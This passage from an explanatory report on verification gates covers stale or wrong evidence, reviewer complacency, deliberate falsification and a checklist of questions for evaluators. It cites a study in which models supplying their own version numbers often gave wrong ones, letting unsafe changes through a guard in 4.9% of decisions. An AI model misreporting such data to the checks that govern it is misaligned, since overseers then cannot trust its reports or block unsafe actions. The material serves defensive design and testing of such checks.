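If the inspectors miscounted the supplier's output, their report is authentic but wrong, and claim E will still pass. Only new information can reveal the error, so the company should compare the claims it accepted with what happened later, such as how many units the supplier delivered. It should then give less authority to sources that are often wrong.

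Reviewers can become careless when most of the blocks they see are mistakes. In the example with 1,000 decisions, a careful reviewer would approve about 79% of the blocked ones, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But a rate close to 100% would mean bad decisions are getting through. Blocking fewer good decisions will probably help more than telling reviewers to concentrate.

### Deliberate falsification

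Tests with planted defects measure how the checks handle ordinary mistakes. Someone who wants a false claim accepted can look for the weakest check, so the average miss rate understates the risk. Miss rates for each kind of defect are more useful. People who didn't build the system should also try to get false claims past it.

The best protection is to limit who can write the information the gate relies on. Zheng and colleagues found that this matters even without an attacker. When the version guard used the version number the model supplied, unsafe changes got through in 4.9% of decisions, because some models often gave the wrong number. When the program kept the number itself, no unsafe changes got through. A supplier also shouldn't be able to set the date, authority or source root of its own documents in the company's records. Different people should control the evidence, the rules and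 the log, so that no one person can falsify all three.

### Questions for an evaluator

- How often do the checks miss each kind of defect, and how many cases is each figure based on?
- How many sound decisions does the gate stop, and do the clean test cases resemble the faulty ones?
- Does a verdict change to "undetermined" when somebody removes the evidence for it?
- Who can write or change the dates, labels and dependencies?
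- Who decides which claims each action needs, and do they update the list after something goes wrong?
- Which checks share a model, a source or a database?
- How many exceptions do reviewers approve, and do they refuse the bad ones that testers add?
- Has anyone outside the team that built the system repeated the tests?
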